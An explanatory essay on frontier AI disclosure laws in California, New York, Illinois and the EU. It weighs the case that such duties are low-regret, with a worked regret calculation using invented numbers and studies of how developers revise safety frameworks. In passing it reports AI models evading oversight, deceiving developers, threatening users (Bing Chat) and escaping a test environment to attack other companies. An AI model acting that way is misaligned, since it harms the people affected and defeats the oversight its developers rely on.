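# Transparency and Reporting Duties for Frontier AI as a Low-Regret Policy

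## What the disclosure laws require and where they came from

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to inform the public, or a public body, about the risks of those models. California enacted the first such state law in the US, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union's AI Act contains related duties. A disclosure duty in the strict sense requires a company only to publish or report information, not to meet a set safety standard. Supporters call such duties low-regret because they impose little burden if advanced AI proves manageable and are valuable if it does not. That claim is hard to judge in general because the statutes differ over who must report, what they must report, to whom and how quickly.

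### Frontier models and the pace of progress

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on a broad body of data and that people can adapt to many different tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. "Frontier" models are the most capable of these at a given time. A statute needs a more precise definition, so the American laws use the amount of computing power used in training. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used the same threshold for reports on training runs. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, but developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they test capability afterwards.

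Developers know far more about these models than governments do. They hold the weights (the numerical parameters adjusted in training), the results of their own safety tests and logs of what the models did when staff used them. Staff may work with a model for months before anyone outside the company can. Officials see the released product and whatever the company chose to write about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that much of the relevant technical knowledge is inside the companies, so a government that received all the raw data would still need people able to interpret it.

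How much this gap matters depends partly on how smoothly capabilities grow. Progress is smooth when observers can anticipate the next level from the trend. If three successive models solve 20, 30 and 40 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks, a regulator who knows those scores can prepare for a model that solves about half. Progress is sudden if the next model instead solves 85 per cent and observers could not have predicted this from the earlier results.

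Progress also counts as sudden when it comes faster than institutions can respond, even if everyone could predict it. If a capability doubles every four months and a legislature needs a year to amend a statute, the capability will be eight times the level that prompted the bill by the time the amendment passes. Recursive self-improvement, where AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, is one way this could happen. Ziosi and her co-authors list it among the problems that California has yet to address.

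### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law went well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against mass-casualty and similarly grave harms and to keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's Attorney General could have sued developers that failed to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised a related concern that such laws can miss smaller models that reach troubling capabilities through more efficient training.

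After the veto, Newsom turned to a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, became known for the phrase "trust but verify".

The idea starts from what Ziosi calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. "Trust but verify" is meant to let governments act now on the shortage of evidence itself. They trust companies to design their own risk management, on the reasoning that companies understand the technology best, provided the companies disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies get the means to verify what the companies claim about risks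 and safeguards. Cuéllar, who has since moved to the frontier developer Anthropic, is also one of Ziosi's co-authors, so this account of the idea comes partly from one of the people who devised it.

The Carnegie Endowment observed that state bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed that pattern. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

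California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that explain the lawmakers' reasons. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Lawmakers also wanted prompt incident reports so that the state could respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. They acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day also pose catastrophic risks, and left that to future legislation. They wrote that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care, which SB 53 encourages but does not define.

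### What SB 53 requires

The law covers two groups. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply to this second group.

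Nearly everything in the law turns on "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
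- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes a fall in a company's share price, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form. It would also exclude a model that caused many small harms if no single incident exceeded the threshold.

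SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework", on its website. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights against theft. Another topic is the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it. The developer, not the state, chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and it must then comply with what it wrote. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

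A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any restrictions, and provide a way to get in touch. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, satisfies the duty if it contains this information. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, but doesn't include access given mainly for development or evaluation. A company that uses a model only internally therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it.

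A large frontier developer must separately send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see them.

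Cal OES also receives the incident reports. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event, from certain thefts of model weights to certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may pass incident reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the public will get an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, beginning in January 2027.

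Employees are the remaining source of information. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to silence or punish staff who have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. These employees can take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. The new protection extends only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to everyone else. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who raised the concern every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter.

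The law allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

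Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. It covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

SB 53 also requires yearly reviews to keep its definitions current. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Any change would take another act of the Legislature.

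### New York, Illinois and the European Union

According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with text close to SB 53, often word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

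New York's law differs from California's mostly in its administration. Developers report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which is funded by the large developers. Each large developer must file an ownership statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. A developer needs the office's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on its own schedule, while in California it only has to notify Cal OES. The New York office may also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, a broader power than SB 53 gives Cal OES. Another bill in the New York State Senate would amend the penalty section again but keep the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

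Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must retain an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier text, listed a missed audit among the failures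 punishable by a fine.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models in all three states. The firm is mistaken in also counting Illinois's anonymous reporting channel, with its monthly and quarterly updates, as an advance on California, since SB 53 contains the same requirement. Its comparison with New York is correct because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

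The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must evaluate these models and mitigate the systemic risks, as well as report on them. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, belongs to this class. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, points out that the reach of this duty depends on a single definition and that its scope is legally uncertain. Much of the practical detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply.

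| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | As California | As California | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
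| Published | Safety framework; transparency report at each release | As California | As California, plus redacted audit report | Code: summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
| Reported to authorities | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | As California, plus ownership statement | As New York, plus redacted audit report | Serious incidents; under the Code, also the full framework and model reports |
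| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As New York | Act: without undue delay; Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Annual | No annual compliance audit; Code calls for outside model evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

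More states may pass disclosure laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws, and finds signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks. But on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

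The state laws allow for a federal standard. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Cal OES may designate a federal reporting regime that developers can follow instead of California's incident rules if it is at least substantially equivalent to them. New York has a similar provision. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

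## The argument that disclosure is low-regret

Some supporters of disclosure laws expect AI to surpass people at almost everything within about a decade. Others expect it to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both groups can back the same laws because the argument for disclosure does not rest on either forecast. It has four premises:

- Nobody knows how far or how fast AI will develop.
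- Disclosure costs developers little.
- Disclosure produces evidence that governments will need whatever policy they choose later.
- Disclosure leaves those later choices open.

If all four are true, a government that passes a disclosure law has little to lose. Developers will have done some unnecessary paperwork if AI proves manageable, but if it proves dangerous, officials will know more than they otherwise would have.

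### An uncertain path

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI make the most detailed case for acting under this uncertainty. They start from a real possibility that "transformative AI", which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. They also assume that nobody can yet predict its capabilities or risks, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but start building that capacity immediately.

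Opponents of regulating on the basis of forecasts argue that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, built on a model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year.

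Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave a more technical example in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Developers want models that can learn new skills while they work. They might get there by letting a model take in far more text at once, which would barely change the problem for regulators. Or they might find a way for a model to alter its own weights in response to everything it encounters, which would create very different risks. Ball did not want to write laws that assumed either outcome, but he thought some steps would be good in both.

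The evidence on the speed of progress is also mixed. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Anthropic that suggest its Mythos models began a steeper trend. But the independent research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues think a sharp acceleration becomes more likely as AI takes over more of the research that produces new models, though shortages of computing power or data could prevent one.

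### What disclosure costs and what it produces

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models regularly report their safety test results and security measures. It dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of testing the models and writing up the results. Their better evidence is that the companies, when consulted, asked for changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea.

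Much of the work of complying with disclosure rules may happen anyway. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most burdensome practices that such rules might require, including risk assessments.

A law that makes a company publish a document it already publishes adds almost no burden, but it also reveals almost nothing new. The benefit has to come from companies that would otherwise publish less or withhold bad news.

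Without a duty to keep records, companies may never create some of the evidence about AI risks. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues note, never published a report on its cause. They also cite standard legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, since a plaintiff might later use the document in court. Requiring companies to summarize only the assessments they choose to make would leave part of this problem in place.

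Winter and Bullock add that an agency that begins collecting information now can learn how to store, interpret and share it securely, while one that starts in an emergency will make more mistakes, some of which will expose companies' secrets. They recommend requiring both publication and confidential reports. Publication allows academics, journalists and rival companies to check a developer's claims, and confidential reports can contain details that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish.

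### Whether disclosure keeps options open

Opponents of regulation worry that reporting duties are a first step towards stricter regulation. An agency with new powers and a steady supply of alarming reports may find reasons to use those powers. Bullock (2026) admits he cannot rule this out. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers to adopt them, and that nobody should protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses.

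Ball worries more about the office that receives the information than about the information. He expects people whose jobs are at risk from AI, such as teachers, to press any central AI regulator to protect those jobs, whatever its original purpose. He would prefer private bodies to supervise developers, with the government licensing those bodies and occasionally checking their work.

Disclosure laws also commit a state to some contested choices. Ball tried to keep the threshold of 10^26 operations out of SB 53 and expects it to age badly. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define a frontier model and update the definition regularly. In California, an agency can only recommend a new definition to the Legislature.

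People who want strict regulation now may find Bullock's approach too weak, but he thinks they should still prefer it to the status quo. That is reasonable as long as a disclosure law does not take the place of the stricter law they want.

### What its supporters mean by "low-regret"

Fist and colleagues use the term most directly. They wrote their list of "23 low-regret policy recommendations" for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government in July 2026 to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. They looked for measures that would:

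- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

In a shorter version, Fist and Khan describe the aim as minimal downside if the risks prove overblown. This standard mainly tests how a policy performs if nothing goes wrong, so a policy can meet it and still perform badly if something does.

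Only one of the 23 recommendations is a disclosure mandate. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and require transparency about risk management, incidents and "model behavior specifications", which set out the values and rules a developer trains a model to follow. It would let companies decide whether to publish more detailed measurements, such as the share of their research done by AI. The other recommendations include tighter controls on chip exports and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. The institute therefore applies the term "low-regret" to a package in which disclosure plays a small part.

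Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". It is radical because they want governments to be willing to spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preserving their options. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quoted this passage in issue 456 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on companies would be negligible. Disclosure is one of Winter and Bullock's top priorities, but they also want government testing of models, better protection of model weights and a large effort to hire experts. They don't recommend much broader emergency powers, because a government could abuse them.

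Ball is more cautious. He opposed SB 1047 partly because he thought its liability rules were premature. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Ball concluded that capabilities would advance much faster than he had expected, and he later supported SB 53. The podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, summarizes Ball's position as a preference for "robust" interventions that society is unlikely to regret, and lists transparency and whistleblower protection among the measures that "help in almost any future". This summary fits Ball's view that governments can take small steps now and should leave ambitious ones until they know more.

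The widest agreement appeared in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that practical obstacles will keep the effects of AI gradual. Three of the scenario's authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it any time soon. Yet all five agree that the law should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should regularly evaluate their systems, and that governments need more technical expertise. They also agree that rapid progress inside a company would be dangerous if kept secret, although they disagree about whether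 such progress is likely.

This is strong evidence that support for disclosure does not depend on one view of the future. But all five authors want disclosure together with audits and a more capable government, so their agreement is weaker evidence that disclosure alone would work.

### The dispute over evidence

Casper and his co-authors wrote their paper in response to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. Newsom had used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting a "highly committal" policy. They reasoned that a restrictive law is burdensome and hard to reverse, so a government should be fairly sure the danger is real before passing one.

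Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is valuable but object that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research to delay regulation. If governments must have strong evidence before they can require companies to provide any, they may never get it.

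Their solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation, which they compare to a nutrition label, governs how developers work. Scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a label sooner, because the label helps reduce the uncertainty. They call such measures "evidence-seeking" and list fifteen, including registration of frontier models, reports on risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

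They also criticize Bommasani's group for proposing milestones too vague to guide anyone and for not disclosing that five of its members had ties to AI companies. The second complaint is a reason to read the article carefully, but it does not refute the argument.

The two groups are closer on disclosure than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors applied their high standard only to highly committal policy. They also called for incident reporting and asked policymakers to investigate transparency requirements, but did not say what regulators should do. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led the California working group that recommended "trust but verify".

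They would disagree more over how much of a commitment each duty is. Casper and colleagues say that if a registration rule covers a company it shouldn't, the harm is some extra paperwork. That seems right for registration. But their process rules would also let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. This could change what a company has to pay after an accident, so it resembles the liability provisions in SB 1047 that Ball considered premature. The argument for evidence-seeking policy is most convincing for duties that only require a company to inform someone.

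### How to calculate regret

None of these authors calculates regret, but decision theory has a standard definition. The regret of a policy in a given world is the loss it leads to there, minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have led to in the same world:

R(a, w) = L(a, w) − min_b L(b, w)

In this formula, *a* is the chosen policy, *w* is the world that turns out to be real, *L* is the loss, and *b* runs through all the available policies. A cautious government can then find the largest regret that each policy might cause and choose the policy for which this figure is smallest. This is the minimax regret rule:

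choose the *a* that minimizes max_w R(a, w)

The rule does not require anyone to agree on probabilities, so it suits a debate in which people hold such different forecasts.

The numbers in the next table are invented to illustrate the method. Each cell gives a loss, with the regret in brackets. "Licensing" means a developer needs government approval before it can release a frontier model. "Power to act" means a public body already has the authority to investigate a developer, require changes or restrict a model.

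| Policy | Smooth and benign | Smooth and dangerous | Sudden and dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 (0) | 60 (50) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Disclosure alone | 2 (2) | 20 (10) | 95 (55) | 55 |
| Licensing | 30 (30) | 10 (0) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Disclosure plus power to act | 4 (4) | 12 (2) | 50 (10) | 10 |

In the benign world, the best policy is to have no rule. Disclosure adds a loss of only 2, while licensing adds 30 because it delays useful products. In the smooth and dangerous world, disclosure alone reduces the loss from 60 to 20, since each report makes the trend clearer and legislators have time to respond. In the sudden and dangerous world, disclosure alone reduces the loss by only 5, to 95, because the harm arrives before anyone can pass a law. Licensing does best there, with a loss of 40, so the regret of disclosure alone is 95 − 40 = 55.

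If a legislature can choose only between disclosure and no rule, disclosure has a maximum regret of 2, because it does slightly worse than no rule in the benign world and better in the other two. Having no rule has a maximum regret of 40. Disclosure is an excellent bet on this comparison, which is the one its supporters usually have in mind.

When the legislature can also choose licensing or a power to act, the maximum regret of disclosure alone rises from 2 to 55. The costs and benefits of disclosure do not change, but a legislature that chooses it now passes up a much better option. Whether disclosure is low-regret therefore depends on what else could pass. Winter and Bullock argued in April 2026 that far more sweeping measures, such as a ban on new data centres, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. But there are policies between disclosure and a ban, and Illinois enacted one of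 them, an annual audit requirement, less than three months later.

The advantage of adding a power to act depends heavily on the loss of 50 in the sudden and dangerous world. If the agency has the authority it needs but reacts so slowly that the loss is 90, the policy's maximum regret is 90 − 40 = 50, and licensing, at 30, is the better choice. The two policies tie when the loss is 70, so in this example a power to act beats licensing only if the agency can prevent more than 30 of the 100 units of harm that would occur with no rule.

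The cost of disclosure matters much less here. It could rise tenfold, from 2 to 20, without changing the maximum regret of disclosure alone, which comes entirely from the sudden and dangerous world. Ball would probably question the loss of 4 assigned to a power to act in the benign world. The real figure could be far higher if interest groups took over the agency and used it to keep useful AI out of their professions.

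A weakness of minimax regret is that it gives an unlikely world as much weight as a likely one. Someone willing to estimate probabilities can compare average losses instead. Disclosure alone adds a loss of 2 if there is no danger. If danger could only arrive smoothly, disclosure would avoid a loss of 40 when it did, so it would beat having no rule once the probability of danger exceeded about 5 per cent. If danger could only arrive suddenly, disclosure would avoid a loss of only 5, and the probability would have to exceed about 29 per cent. People who mainly fear a sudden jump in capabilities therefore have less reason to value disclosure alone than people who fear a steady climb.

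### What a report is worth

The premise that disclosure produces useful evidence also has a precise form. The value of information is the amount by which the expected loss falls when a government can decide after it reads a report instead of before:

V = min_a E[L(a, w)] − E_r[ min_a E[L(a, w) | r] ]

Here *E* stands for a probability-weighted average and *r* for what the report reveals. The first term is the expected loss if the government has to choose now. The second is the expected loss if it can wait for the report and choose the best policy given what it reveals.

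Suppose a government can choose only between no rule and licensing, with the losses from the table. It believes there is an 80 per cent chance of the smooth and benign world and a 20 per cent chance of the smooth and dangerous one. Without a report, the expected loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12 with no rule and 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 with licensing, so the government chooses no rule.

If developers' reports always reveal which world is real, the government can introduce licensing only when necessary. Its expected loss falls to 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the reports are worth 10. If they reveal the danger only half the time when it exists, and never raise a false alarm, they are worth 5. Both figures exceed disclosure's cost of 2 in the table.

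But if the government cannot introduce licensing, or can do so only after the harm has happened, even accurate reports are worth nothing to it. Information made no difference in the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite safety warnings and which was destroyed on that flight, its tenth. Casper and colleagues mention that its nine earlier successful missions helped to persuade engineers to neglect the warnings.

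A report can also change decisions outside government. A developer may take more care if it knows others will read its risk assessment, and the companies that buy its models may demand better safeguards. Casper and colleagues expect documentation to have this effect when the public and the courts can examine it. Confidential reports to an agency would have less of this effect.

### When the argument holds

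The calculations show that disclosure is low-regret only if its cost is small compared with the harm it might prevent. In the example, disclosure would still be worthwhile if it cost a good deal more, but a duty that reveals nothing new would not be worth even a small cost.

The reports also have to be informative, meaning they must look different when something is wrong. The Institute for Progress doubts that current laws ensure this. It says neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident, in which its models escaped their test environment and attacked other companies.

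Someone who receives the reports must be able to act on them in time. Supporters are least confident about this condition. Winter and Bullock write that state governments generally lack the capacity to process detailed confidential reports securely, and would prefer that a federal agency collect them. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to prepare guidelines for a period of very rapid progress, including thresholds for unacceptable risk, but they do not ask the government to commit to following them. Neither proposal would guarantee that an agency could restrict a model on the day a report showed it was dangerous.

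Finally, disclosure must not displace stronger rules. Winter and Bullock see it as a foundation for independent audits and, if necessary, more demanding regulation. If legislators treat disclosure as a substitute for these, or if a federal disclosure law prevents states from going further, disclosure plus power to act is no longer an available policy. Disclosure alone would then look better under the regret formula, which compares a policy only with the alternatives that remain, even though the loss in the sudden and dangerous world would still be 95.

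## Publishing safety frameworks and model reports

Before SB 53, a developer's safety framework was a voluntary promise. If a company wrote that it would not release a model capable of serious cyberattacks without certain safeguards, and then released one anyway, no California law dealt specifically with the breach. SB 53 lets the state penalize a large developer for such a breach without dictating what the developer promises.

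Readers can compare the report a developer publishes at each release with its framework, and the Attorney General can sue if the developer did not follow the framework. The court only has to decide whether the developer did the testing it promised, which is a much more familiar question for a judge than how much testing makes a model safe.

The drawback is that the developer also controls how easy it is to prove a breach. A company breaks a promise to have two outside groups test every model if only one does so, but it can hardly break a promise to involve outside experts where appropriate. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, so the duty's value depends heavily on what developers choose to write, and a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer vague wording.

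### What developers have promised

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The researchers quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

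Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. To check whether the criteria were too demanding for a young industry, Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20 per cent. The median score for appointing a senior executive to oversee risk was zero, although doing so requires no scientific breakthrough.

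For SB 53, the wording of the commitments matters more than the total scores. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without specifying a measurable condition. Most kept discretion over major decisions such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if the whole industry became less careful, each company could lower its standards without breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies had kept their commitments. They added that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a developer's own framework under SB 53.

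The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether the company acts on it. The scoring also required judgement, and one of the study's co-authors, Siméon Campos, led the earlier paper that the benchmark came from. The study dates from before SB 53 took effect, so the law's penalties cannot explain the vague wording, although they give companies little reason to change it.

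Companies do not seem to become steadily more open on their own. Zhu notes in *Silent Revision* (2026) that scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on the kinds of information they disclose, rose at first and then fell. This strengthens the case for a legal duty, because companies might publish less if publication stays voluntary.

### How the promises change

A developer can rewrite a commitment it finds inconvenient. SB 53 requires the developer to justify a material change, but not to identify each commitment that has changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how many changes a reader would miss.

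Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

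The companies gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The other four revisions were by xAI, which gave no account of any of them. In 118 of the 392 cases, readers of the company's account would not have learned even what general kind of commitment had changed. In another 134, the company named the commitment or its general kind but did not explain the change. Zhu calculates a "silent revision rate" in two ways:

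strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64 per cent

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30 per cent

The next table gives Zhu's results for the eight revisions. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
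| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

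Longer explanations did not help much. The strict rate tended to be lower when a company listed more separate changes. Its link to the number of words was weaker, though eight revisions are too few to be sure of either relationship. The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

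Some changes made the commitments harder to check later. Google DeepMind previously set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research and development relative to 2020–2024 rates. The new version refers to "historical rates" and gives no number, although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and did not list this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

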